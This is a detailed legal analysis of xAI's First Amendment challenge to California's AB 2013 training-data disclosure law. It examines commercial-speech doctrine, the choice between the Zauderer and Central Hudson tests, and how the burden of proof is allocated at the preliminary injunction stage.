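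A second gap is that *Stolfi* was about economic information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, supporting California on appeal, omit the word "economic" when they quote the key phrase as "product-specific . . . information". Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are about what a product is made from, not what it costs. *Stolfi* therefore does not settle the matter by itself, and California also needs the cases on product warnings and labels.

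The judge held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed in its claim that AB 2013 regulates noncommercial speech. He could reconsider the classification on a fuller record.

### Is training data an ingredient?

Among California's supporters, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls AB 2013 the functional equivalent of an ingredient label, and also compares it to alcohol percentages, lists of drug ingredients and country-of-origin labels on meat. Buyers can't discover these facts by looking at the product, and a company that states them does not endorse anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues more broadly that courts should review laws less strictly when they help accurate information about commercial products circulate. In a brief covered by MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California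 AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers and policy groups go further, saying that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data.

xAI has used the comparison itself. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, its lawyers likened training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when they were arguing that the data are trade secrets. The group says that xAI cannot have it both ways. That is a fair debating point but not a decisive one, because a recipe can be both a list of ingredients and a secret. Secrecy may not matter much at this step anyway. Judge Koh noted that PhRMA had cited no authority for giving confidentiality a role in the First Amendment analysis, though she added that Oregon's law protected most trade secrets.

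The comparison to a food label has limits because, unlike flour, much of a chatbot's training data is other people's speech, and the choice of that data affects the chatbot's output. Someone who sees a model as a kind of publication might compare the summary to a bibliography that the state forces an author to print. AB 2013 also comes closer to requiring developers to explain their choices, whereas a food maker doesn't have to explain on the label why it chose each ingredient.

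Most of the twelve topics, though, cover plain facts such as quantities and dates, and for these the label is the better comparison. Developers offer their models to the public as products, and people choosing among them have practical reasons to want these facts. Judge Koh's answer to a similar worry about hidden messages also helps California. She wrote that shoppers know the government picked the headings on a nutrition label, so they will attribute any message in that choice to the government. Judge Bea replied that this reasoning would excuse any compelled statement, which is a good objection to using it alone.

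### xAI's replies on appeal

By mid-May 2026, xAI had asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the order. Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that the company called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom." Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology list xAI's main arguments on commercial speech and answer each one.

The summaries don't propose a sale, and xAI argues that the Supreme Court has defined commercial speech as only speech that does no more than propose a transaction. It cites *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a case about mushroom growers who had to pay for advertising. Its opponents correctly point out that the sentence xAI relies on reads "usually defined", and both *X Corp.* and *Stolfi* treat the definition as a starting point. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)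 quotes California's answer that giving consumers facts for choosing between models is "classic commercial speech". The word "classic" is an overstatement, because the summaries, unlike advertisements, would qualify only under exceptions that the Ninth Circuit has called limited.

AB 2013 also covers systems that people use for free, where a transaction may be less obvious. *X Corp.* partly supports California on this point, because Judge Smith accepted that a social network's terms of service may be commercial speech even though most people pay nothing to use it.

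**xAI has no economic motive to publish the summaries.** It sued because it would rather not disclose anything. California's supporters reply that if lack of motive were enough on its own, most mandatory product warnings would fall outside commercial speech. Food companies don't want to advertise saturated fat, drug companies don't want to advertise dangerous interactions, and states have little need to compel statements that sellers are eager to make. Judge Koh made the same point about warnings that run against a seller's interests. xAI can answer that *X Corp.* did count the absence of a motive against California. But that was one of several considerations, and the opinion relied mainly on the political views that the reports would reveal.

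The Oregon law in *Stolfi* requires manufacturers to report to a state agency, which decides what to publish, while AB 2013 makes developers post the summary on their own websites. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology call this distinction irrelevant. They say Judge Bernal cited *Stolfi* for the more general point that courts designed the *Bolger* factors for advertising and that the factors are less useful for compelled disclosures.

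Judge Koh called the Bolger tests "inapt" specifically for reports to the government, and she counted required disclosures in advertisements as part of the setting in which the commercial-speech rules developed. xAI can fairly object that applying her remark about the tests to AB 2013 reads too much into one passage.

The objection does not affect Judge Koh's holding. She classed Oregon's reports as commercial speech on the assumption that they deserved no more lenient treatment than direct disclosures, and her precedents, which concerned phone warnings and landlord notices, also involved direct disclosures. The difference between the two laws could matter more later, when a court asks whether California could have achieved its aim with less interference, because she treated publication by the state as the milder method.

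**Two topics concern purpose.** A developer must describe how its datasets further the system's "intended purpose" and the intended purpose of any cleaning or modification of the data. xAI compares these topics to AB 587, which the Ninth Circuit faulted for making platforms reveal their "opinions about and reasons for" their policies. California's supporters answer that it is uncontroversial what AI systems are for and why developers clean data, and they cite an IBM explainer on data cleaning.

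xAI's best reply is that data cleaning can involve political judgement. Much of it is routine, as xAI's opponents suggest, such as deleting duplicate pages or broken text. But a developer might also remove sources it considers propaganda, or reduce the share of news sites it thinks lean one way. To describe the purpose of that cleaning truthfully, the developer would have to publish a political judgement under its own name. An explainer on routine cleaning does not rebut this argument.

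California still has two good responses. First, AB 2013 does not name any political categories, whereas AB 587 required companies to report on hate speech and misinformation by name. Second, AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could perhaps write only that it filtered the data to improve accuracy, much as Oregon accepted a short list of reasons for a price increase in *Stolfi*. It is uncertain whether California would accept so little. Oregon told the court what it would accept, and a similar assurance from Bonta would weaken xAI's argument considerably.

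The other ten topics could survive even if xAI is right about purpose. In *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit blocked only the reports on the listed kinds of content and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without them. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit repeated that courts should normally strike down only the invalid part of a state law.

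## Why did the judge apply Central Hudson and not Zauderer?

After classifying the summaries as commercial speech, Judge Bernal applied the Central Hudson test rather than the more lenient Zauderer test, which is reserved for factual and uncontroversial disclosures. His reason is hard to reconcile with binding Ninth Circuit decisions, although California won the ruling anyway.

### A banned advertisement and an incomplete one

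In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. After the shortage ended, the commission kept the ban in 1977 to encourage conservation, and one of the utilities sued. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980), the Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly advanced it. But the Court struck down the ban because it also stopped the company from promoting efficient uses of electricity, such as heat pumps.

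In Central Hudson, the case that produced the stricter test, the justices suggested milder measures than a ban, including compelled disclosure. The commission could, for example, require the company to state in its advertisements how efficient and expensive its service was.

Five years later the Court reviewed a compelled disclosure. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised in 36 newspapers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive. He included a drawing of the device and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might still owe costs, such as court charges. Ohio disciplined him for the drawing, for using legal advice to attract clients, and for the omission.

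In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the Central Hudson test to Ohio's restrictions on drawings and legal advice in a lawyer's advertisements, and Ohio lost on both. Ohio had also disciplined the lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no fees without disclosing that they might owe costs. On that omission, the Court asked only whether the disclosure rule was reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and Ohio won. Many people don't know that lawyers distinguish fees from costs, and the Court thought the risk of confusion so obvious that Ohio didn't need a survey to prove it.

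The Court treated the two kinds of rule differently because a ban keeps information from buyers, while a disclosure rule gives them more and leaves the seller free to say everything else it wants to say. The Court therefore called an advertiser's interest in withholding facts about its services "minimal". It set a limit, however, because a disclosure rule might be so burdensome that it discouraged advertising altogether, for example by requiring a warning as long as the advertisement itself.

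Ohio's rule both compelled a disclosure and prevented deception. The disagreement over AB 2013 is whether a law must do both to qualify for the lenient test.

### The judge's two paragraphs

Judge Bernal briefly and tentatively chose Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has made limited use of Zauderer outside misleading advertising. In the extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that Central Hudson "would appear to be more on-point given existing caselaw". He cited one case, *Milavetz*, for the point that the Court had used Central Hudson when advertising was not misleading, and he wrote that AB 2013 is "even further afield" from Zauderer's origins. He also wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the Zauderer conditions met, but he did not make that finding.

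The passage begins by stating that "Plaintiff contends that Zauderer" provides the appropriate standard. This is odd because xAI, the plaintiff, would be most likely to lose under Zauderer, and its motion cites neither Zauderer nor Central Hudson. xAI argues for strict scrutiny and, failing that, for intermediate scrutiny as the Supreme Court described it in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protests outside abortion clinics.

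California had much more reason than xAI to want Zauderer. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the state's argument that AB 2013 "requires only the disclosure of factual and commercial information", which is close to the Zauderer wording. xAI might have mentioned the test in its reply or at the hearing, but it had nothing to gain by asking for it. The judge probably meant "Defendant". The apparent slip does not affect his reasoning, but anyone who takes the sentence literally will think that xAI conceded that the lenient test applied and received a more protective one than it had requested.

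### What *Milavetz* decided

*Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010) is an awkward authority for choosing Central Hudson, because the Supreme Court applied Zauderer in that case. A 2005 federal law required firms that advertised help with debts to state that they were debt relief agencies and that they helped people file for bankruptcy. Milavetz, a Minnesota law firm, objected to the required statement and wanted the Court to apply Central Hudson, as it had in *In re R.M.J.* (1982).

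In *R.M.J.*, Missouri reprimanded a lawyer over his advertisements. The state's rules let lawyers describe their fields of practice only in approved terms, and he had written "real estate" instead of "property law". He had also listed the courts where he could practise, which the rules did not permit. The Supreme Court reversed the reprimand because the state had not shown that any of this was likely to mislead anyone.

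In *Milavetz*, the Court distinguished *R.M.J.* because Missouri had barred a lawyer from making accurate statements, whereas Congress was requiring firms to add one. Judge Bernal's summary is accurate but incomplete. The Court did say that it had applied *Central Hudson* to statements that were not misleading, but a state had prohibited those statements, and AB 2013 does not prohibit any.

*Milavetz* doesn't settle the matter for California either. The Supreme Court followed *Zauderer* in that case partly because the law targeted inherently misleading advertisements, which promised debt relief without mentioning that it might involve bankruptcy. AB 2013 requires disclosure from every covered developer, including one that has never advertised anything about its data. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided which test applies to a disclosure law that does not target deception, but the Ninth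 Circuit has.

### Phones and soft drinks

In 2015 Berkeley, California, began requiring shops to show mobile phone buyers a short notice on a handout or poster. The notice said that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that a person who carries a connected phone in a pocket may exceed those limits, and that the phone's manual explains safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued. The city did not defend the notice as a way to correct misleading sales claims, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether Zauderer applies to disclosures that are not meant to prevent deception.

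In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer did apply. The majority required a substantial government interest, but it counted any interest that was more than trivial as substantial, and public health easily qualified. It found each sentence of the notice that Berkeley required phone retailers to give customers literally true. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought customers would take the notice as a whole to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous. The Supreme Court had told the panel to reconsider its first decision in light of *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-centre case, and the panel reached the same conclusion.

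San Francisco had meanwhile tried to require that advertisements for sugary drinks devote at least 20 percent of their space to a warning that added sugar contributes to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The Ninth Circuit heard the challenge, *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), with eleven judges, whose decisions bind the court's usual three-judge panels. The majority agreed that Zauderer applies even when a required disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception. But it blocked the warning because the evidence suggested that one half that size would work. A required disclosure can therefore fail even Zauderer's lenient test, at least where it crowds out the seller's own message.

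A trial judge in California has to follow these two Ninth Circuit decisions even if the Supreme Court has not gone as far. The published extracts from the order mention neither decision. Berkeley's notice was not part of an advertisement, so the lack of a close link between AB 2013 and advertising does not explain why the judge chose Central Hudson. xAI might stress that both cities were warning people about health risks, which AB 2013 does not do. But the Ninth Circuit did not limit Zauderer to health, and a page of facts about training data is less likely to hurt a developer than a diabetes warning is to hurt a drinks company.

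The "existing caselaw" the judge mentioned may be *Stolfi*, the decision on Oregon's drug-price reports that he relied on elsewhere. In that case, Judge Koh applied Central Hudson without first deciding whether Zauderer applied, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that other courts have done the same. This approach works only if the law passes Central Hudson, the stricter test. Judge Bernal concluded that he could not yet tell whether AB 2013 does, so he had to decide whether Zauderer applied.

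### xAI's narrow reading, and the replies

On appeal, xAI argues that *Zauderer* does not apply because the Supreme Court has used the test only for misleading advertising, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Judge Bernal gave nearly the same reason. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe limiting *Zauderer* in this way as a minority position among courts, and the Ninth Circuit, which is hearing the appeal, rejected it in *CTIA*. xAI's original motion cited *CTIA* only for its remark that irreparable harm is relatively easy to show in speech cases.

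There is a respectable argument for limiting Zauderer to laws that prevent deception. If a state may compel any accurate fact that might interest a customer, it can make companies publish a great deal about themselves with little scrutiny from judges. Under the narrower rule, a state could make a seller complete a half-truth, but it would need better reasons to compel speech from a seller that had said nothing. In *It's Time to End Zauderer as Chevron for the First Amendment*, Broggi (2025) compares the test to Chevron, the now-abandoned doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and objects that judges now defer in the same way to state legislatures that restrict speech. That is an argument for changing the law, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel can't accept it without finding a way around *CTIA* and *American Beverage*.

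Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defend the broad reading mainly with those two decisions. They argue that Central Hudson governs restrictions on commercial speech and any compelled disclosure that fails the Zauderer conditions. They also deny that the Supreme Court has limited Zauderer to misleading advertising. They point out that in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Court cited it when telling lower courts how to review rules that made social-media platforms explain their decisions to users. This helps California a little, but the lower courts in *Moody* had already applied Zauderer to those rules, and the justices were sending the cases back, so they did not need to decide how far the test extends.

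The brief's examples from other circuits are more useful. One is the D.C. Circuit's 2014 decision upholding mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. Those labels told buyers where a product's contents came from, much as AB 2013 requires developers to give the sources of their data, and they did not correct a deception or warn of a danger.

California had already relied on Zauderer to defend AB 587, its law on social-media reports, in the Attorney General's *Answering Brief* on appeal. The trial judge in that case had agreed that Zauderer applied. California lost the appeal because the reports were not commercial speech, so the decision did not narrow Zauderer for disclosures that are commercial speech.

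Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (2026) reports that California and Legal Advocates are asking for "rational basis" review of AB 2013, the undemanding test that courts apply to most economic regulation, while xAI still wants strict scrutiny. California would have to show slightly more than the "rational basis" label suggests, because *CTIA* requires a more than trivial interest and *American Beverage* shows that a court will look at the burden.

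The Knight First Amendment Institute also wants a relaxed standard. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises its brief, argues that AB 2013 meets that standard because the law advances the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to unduly burden xAI's speech. The institute adds that large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems, and that transparency would help people make decisions as consumers and as citizens. The point about citizens can hurt California as well as help it, because the more the summaries matter to political choices, the more easily xAI can argue that they are not merely commercial.

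### What the choice changed

The judge ruled for California even under Central Hudson, the stricter test. A company that can't show it will probably win under Central Hudson can't show it under Zauderer, which favours the state more. A cautious judge could reasonably deny the injunction on that ground and leave Zauderer for later.

Applying Central Hudson rather than Zauderer made xAI's prospects look better. Judge Bernal found "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits under Central Hudson". Under Zauderer, his view that consumers could make some use of the summaries would nearly establish the required reasonable connection. His doubt about the law's breadth would matter much less, because California would not have to prove that it had chosen a suitably limited measure. xAI's remaining arguments would be that the disclosures are not factual, are controversial, or are too burdensome.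 Transformer reports a wider worry among supporters of AI transparency laws that even intermediate review would give companies firmer ground for suing and might delay legislation.

### Where "uncontroversial" ends

California gets the lenient test only if the disclosures meet its conditions. *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), which California lost, best shows the test's limits. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals the state lists as causing cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and California added it to the list. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators thought glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer.

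A divided Ninth Circuit panel held that Zauderer did not cover the glyphosate warning, and that the warning failed Central Hudson. California had offered softer wording that reported the federal agency's view alongside the international agency's. The majority said the overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe, which reputable scientists dispute and the sellers deny, so the warning could fall outside Zauderer even if each sentence in it was true.

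Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that this goes well beyond *CTIA*, the phone case, where the court asked whether sellers were being made "to take sides in a heated political controversy". In the glyphosate case, and in another about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, a scientific dispute was enough. They suggest that judges may be following an unstated rule of thumb and are more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works.

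Most of AB 2013 fares well by that standard. For example, there is no scientific dispute over when xAI first used a dataset, and xAI knows the date. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology add that xAI writes the summary itself, so it can explain any figure that might mislead, whereas the businesses in *Wheat Growers* had to convey a message whose substance the state had chosen. They also say that xAI has dropped its argument that the disclosures are non-factual and controversial. But they oppose xAI in the case, and xAI makes a similar objection when it argues that the topics about purpose force it to reveal opinions.

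### Two of the twelve topics

One topic developers must address under AB 2013 is "whether the datasets include personal information". In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit treated a statement as factual if it was literally true and did not mislead. A developer can check its datasets and answer this question truthfully, but the answer needs care because AB 2013 takes its definition of personal information from California's consumer privacy law. The definition covers information that can reasonably be linked to a particular person or household, but excludes much publicly available information.

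A developer that trained a model only on public web pages naming millions of people might correctly answer "no" when asked whether its data included personal information, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had never encountered anyone's name. A bare "yes" could wrongly suggest that the developer had used private messages when it had only bought one customer list. Because the law doesn't dictate the wording, the developer can prevent either misunderstanding with a sentence of explanation, so the topic meets Zauderer's factual condition.

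It should also meet the other condition. People argue about whether companies should train AI on personal data, but a developer that says it did so is neither defending nor condemning the practice. xAI could reply that after *NIFLA* a controversial subject is enough to defeat the lenient test. But the judges in *CTIA* knew that people disagreed about phone radiation, and they upheld the notice because it did not make shops take a side.

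The topic "how the datasets further the intended purpose" is harder, because it calls for an explanation. A developer might write that it included computer code so that its model could write and correct programs. That aim is a fact the developer knows, but whether the code achieved it is a technical judgement, and a developer with hundreds of datasets may not know what each contributed. Still, this is an ordinary account of how a product works, much closer to a manufacturer's explanation of why a tyre contains steel than to a cancer warning.

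Now suppose that the chatbot's stated purpose is to answer questions about religion fairly, and that the developer has to explain how its choice of religious texts serves that purpose. An honest explanation would include a view of what fairness between religions means, which believers and non-believers could dispute in good faith. Inspecting the data would not settle the dispute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody disputes what AI systems are for. That reply works for the coding model, but for the religious chatbot, the purpose topic would probably fail both conditions if California demanded a full answer.

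How detailed the answer must be is uncertain. In its motion, xAI asked whether it had to reveal "internal strategies regarding how it values individual datasets" or could simply say that the data make its models more effective. The short answer would easily meet the Zauderer conditions but give customers almost no information, and a more informative answer would contain more judgement. For this reason, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid judgements. If a court held that the purpose topic failed the Zauderer conditions but still treated the answers as commercial speech, California would have to defend that topic under Central Hudson, the test Judge Bernal applied to all twelve topics.

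## Why did xAI fall short under Central Hudson, and who had to prove what?

Judge Bernal applied the Central Hudson test in two paragraphs, the first mostly favouring California and the second mostly favouring xAI. (The test also covers whether speech is misleading or promotes something illegal, but that hardly matters when a state orders a company to publish accurate facts.) He then denied the injunction because xAI had not shown that it would probably win. Placing that burden on xAI is the most vulnerable part of his reasoning on speech, because the government usually has to justify its law in First Amendment cases, even at this early stage.

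### Could any consumer use the summaries?

The judge considered the state's interest and the law's usefulness together. When he wrote that it "strains credulity" to call the summaries useless to every consumer, he answered only the most extreme version of xAI's argument. xAI had written that it was "far from clear" how the disclosures were of any value to consumers, but on the same page of its motion it also made a more modest claim, that a list of raw datasets gives the *average* consumer no meaningful information. It also cited a declaration filed with the motion for the point that people without technical expertise can't tell which model is better from the sources or sizes of the datasets. A summary that means nothing to most people who use a chatbot might still tell a hospital's software buyer a lot.

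Under Central Hudson, a state must show that the harms it describes are real and that its rule will relieve them "to a material degree". The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), when it ruled against Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential business clients in person without an invitation. Florida said that such approaches led to fraud and compromised accountants' independence, but it offered no studies or even anecdotes as evidence. California therefore can't meet the requirement by pointing to one consumer who could use a summary.

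California may not need a survey, though. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court said states could sometimes rely on history, consensus and "simple common sense". The Ninth Circuit relied on common sense in *Stolfi*, the case about Oregon's drug-price reports. Judge Bernal's remark about credulity also appeals to common sense, and it is most convincing for specialised buyers, like the one in his medical-data example.

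The judge then accepted that evidence might show the "limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important decisions by consumers. The summaries' generality is a problem for both sides. Legislators kept them general partly to protect developers from competitors, but buyers learn less from a more general summary. xAI can't press this point very far, though, because its property claim depends on the summaries revealing a great deal.

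### What "necessary" means

The judge also left open whether AB 2013 is "more extensive than necessary" to achieve transparency for consumers. Read literally, that standard would invalidate almost any disclosure law, since a slightly shorter list of required disclosures is nearly always possible.

The Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in *Board of Trustees of the State University of New York v. Fox* (1989). The university barred most private businesses from operating on its campuses, and campus police arrested a saleswoman who refused to leave a dormitory where she was demonstrating housewares to students. The appeals court thought the university had to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aims. The Supreme Court instead required a reasonable, though not perfect, "fit" between the rule and its purpose, and a scope in proportion to the interest served.

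xAI's arguments about fit look weaker after *Fox*. The company said that consumers would learn more from reports by developers or outside certifiers who test how well models perform, and that it already publishes "model cards" of this kind. It also objected that AB 2013 covers every model released since 2022, including those that consumers no longer use regularly. If California had to use the least restrictive means, either point might be enough. Under *Fox*, California can lose only if the law is out of proportion to its purpose. xAI took the phrase "more extensive than necessary" from *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit was applying strict scrutiny, so its motion makes the requirement sound harder than it is.

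The Supreme Court said in *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993) that numerous and obvious alternatives that burden speech less are still relevant to whether a fit is reasonable. But performance tests can't replace a training-data summary, because a test can show that a model answers medical questions well without showing whether the developer trained it on personal information or copyrighted books. The objection about old models is stronger, since a summary for a model that nobody uses can't help anyone choose.

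A divided Ninth Circuit panel was lenient about fit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. The case concerns SB 253, a California law that requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's note on the decision, reports that the business groups challenging the law proposed two milder versions, in which California would cover only public companies or estimate the emissions itself. The panel treated reports of emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy as commercial speech, and rejected both alternatives for those reports.

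### Milk, meat and "consumer curiosity"

The judge wrote that "'consumer curiosity' alone is generally insufficient" as a substantial state interest. He added that litigation might reveal that California's interests are "not limited to transparency for its own sake". The extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy omit his citations, but he was quoting both phrases, most likely from the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* decision (2025). In that case, Judge Koh found that Oregon wanted fairer bargaining over drug prices as well as better-informed shoppers. If *Stolfi* is the source, he used her conclusion about Oregon to describe what California might show later, although she reached hers after the trial judge had given final judgment on the speech claim.

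The idea that curiosity isn't enough comes from an older case about milk. In the 1990s Vermont required labels on dairy products from cows treated with rBST, a synthetic hormone that increases milk production. The Food and Drug Administration had found no significant difference between that milk and other milk. Vermont defended the law by citing strong consumer interest and the public's right to know, and did not claim that the hormone was dangerous.

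As in xAI's case, the trial judge in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) refused a preliminary injunction, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and Vermont, reversed by two votes to one. The majority applied Central Hudson and wrote that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to compel even an accurate statement. Otherwise, the majority thought, there would be no limit to what states could make manufacturers disclose about their production methods.

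Judge Pierre Leval, dissenting, objected to the word "curiosity" because Vermonters worried about the health of people and cows and about the survival of small dairy farms. He thought the producers wanted to hide the use of the hormone because customers cared about it.

The Second Circuit narrowed *Amestoy* in 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury and said the earlier decision applied only where a state had no purpose beyond satisfying curiosity. But Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, raised a concern like the one in *Amestoy* in 2014, when the D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. He wrote separately that an interest in giving consumers information could not be enough, because that "would be true of any and all disclosure requirements". He voted to uphold the labels because he thought Congress also had a substantial interest in supporting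 American farmers and ranchers.

California can't distinguish its law from *Amestoy* merely by saying that it wants to help people choose, because Vermont's shoppers were also choosing between cartons of milk. The majority in *Amestoy* saw no reason to think that the hormone made any difference to the milk they were buying. California has a much stronger answer here, because training data affect how a model performs. xAI itself argued in its motion that models are only as good as their data, and the judge's medical example is about whether a model is reliable enough to use. The argument is weaker for some of the twelve topics. For example, a buyer will rarely learn much about quality from the date a developer first used a dataset.

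### What "a distinct possibility" means

The judge found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" because he left open the questions of usefulness and fit. xAI could win under Central Hudson if evidence showed that the summaries help hardly anyone, or that the law requires much more than consumers need, but the judge did not yet find either likely.

Judge Bernal could still strike down AB 2013 on a fuller record without contradicting himself, so AI Law Wiki, a reference site, overstates the order when it describes it as the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency law. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported more carefully that xAI had not made the necessary showing "at this stage in the case". It also quoted the state's justice department celebrating a "key win", which is fair, since the state had just defeated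 a motion. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the victory "tempered" by the judge's finding.

Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff that hasn't shown it will probably win can still get a preliminary injunction if it raises "serious questions" about the merits, the balance of hardship tips sharply towards it, and it meets the other requirements. A distinct possibility of winning might well amount to a serious question. But xAI's motion doesn't cite that case. xAI argued under the higher standard of likely success, and the judge applied it.

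### Who carries the burden

Judge Bernal followed the ordinary rule that a party asking for a preliminary injunction doesn't get one if the judge can't tell who will win.

First Amendment cases are different because the government must justify its law at trial. In *Fox*, which made "necessary" easier to satisfy, the Supreme Court also said the state must "affirmatively establish" the reasonable fit. The Court has placed the same burden on the government before trial. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), challengers to a federal law against online material harmful to minors argued that filtering software would burden speech less. The Court said they "must be deemed likely to prevail" unless the government showed that their alternatives would be less effective than the law.

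The clearest illustration is *Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006), in which a small religious group wanted to keep using a sacramental tea that contained an illegal hallucinogen. The trial judge heard evidence about the tea's health risks, found it evenly balanced and granted a preliminary injunction. The government argued that evenly balanced evidence was not enough for a party seeking an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the group, because the government would have had to prove its case at trial under the federal religious-freedom statute, and "the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage track the burdens at trial".

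The Ninth Circuit turned this into a rule in *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), a case about limits on campaign contributions. The plaintiff must first make a colourable, or plausible, claim that the law infringes or threatens its First Amendment rights. The burden then shifts to the government to justify the law. The court repeated the rule in *Doe v. Harris* (2014), when it affirmed a preliminary injunction against a California law that made registered sex offenders report their internet identifiers to the police. The court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Doe*, as Judge Bernal did in xAI's case.

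The rule covers compelled disclosures as well as bans. *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-centre case, also reached the Supreme Court on a request for a preliminary injunction. The majority held that California had the burden of justifying the notice it required in unlicensed centres, even assuming the lenient Zauderer test applied. It ruled against the state partly because its justification was "purely hypothetical".

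If Judge Bernal had followed this rule, xAI would have needed only a colourable claim to shift the burden. He accepted that AB 2013 compels speech, and a distinct possibility of winning is surely more than that. California would then have had to show that the law probably satisfies Central Hudson, and the uncertainty in "It simply remains to be seen" would have counted against California rather than xAI.

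The order is inconsistent about who bore the burden of proof. The judge began by quoting the rule that "the State must establish" that the law meets the test, but ended by faulting xAI for what it had "not demonstrated". The burden-shifting rule does not appear in the published extracts. Bloomberg Law also quotes him criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" and referring to its "heavy burden". That line may concern the property claim, where xAI does bear the burden, so it is weaker evidence that he misplaced the burden on the speech claim than his conclusion under Central Hudson is.

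In the judge's defence, he may have thought that common sense was enough to establish a substantial interest and some usefulness, leaving only the question of fit. But he said that evidence might also undermine the law's usefulness, so he can't have considered that point settled. xAI also gave him little help. In its January motion, it said that California "must show" that the law was narrowly tailored, but cited neither *Thalheimer* nor *O Centro* on who bears the burden before trial. An appeals court that finds this mistake can still rule for California if the state's justification is good enough on the existing record.

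Recent Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that the mistake matters. In *Sanchez*, the climate case, the panel was also reviewing the denial of a preliminary injunction. It credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. California also asserted an interest in preventing misleading environmental claims. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the panel rejected this interest because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. The panel did not wait to see whether California could find better evidence.

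The panel held that the reports SB 253 requires on emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties are not commercial speech, and it applied strict scrutiny. California lost partly because it had submitted no relevant evidence that such reporting reduces emissions. The stricter test makes this part of the decision a less exact guide to xAI's case, but the lack of evidence again counted against the state.

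Eleven days before *Sanchez*, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), another panel left in place a preliminary injunction against a California law that protects employees who skip meetings about their employer's political or religious views. The panel, in an opinion by Judge Tallman, found California's asserted interest in protecting a "captive audience" inadequate under strict scrutiny. The state's justification failed on legal argument rather than evidence, but here too the panel tested it before trial.

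California may not dispute the general rule. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025), an earlier filing in the climate case, the business groups said the state had "tacitly" conceded that the burden shifts when a law compels speech. This claim deserves some caution because it is an opponent's description of California's position.

### Was curiosity California's only interest?

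On appeal, xAI combines the argument about the burden of proof with the *Amestoy* line of cases. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company says that consumer curiosity was the only interest California asserted in the trial court, and that the judge acknowledged this interest was insufficient. xAI accuses the judge of denying the injunction on speculation that California might someday justify the law for a reason nobody has yet identified.

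The complaint about speculation is strong. Evidence that emerges during a lawsuit can show whether a law works, but it is much less likely to reveal which interests a state is asserting, since the state can say what they are. In *Edenfield*, the Supreme Court held that judges applying *Central Hudson* may not replace a state's stated interests with their own suppositions. If California had offered no interest beyond curiosity, the judge should not have denied the injunction in the hope that the state would later offer a stronger one.

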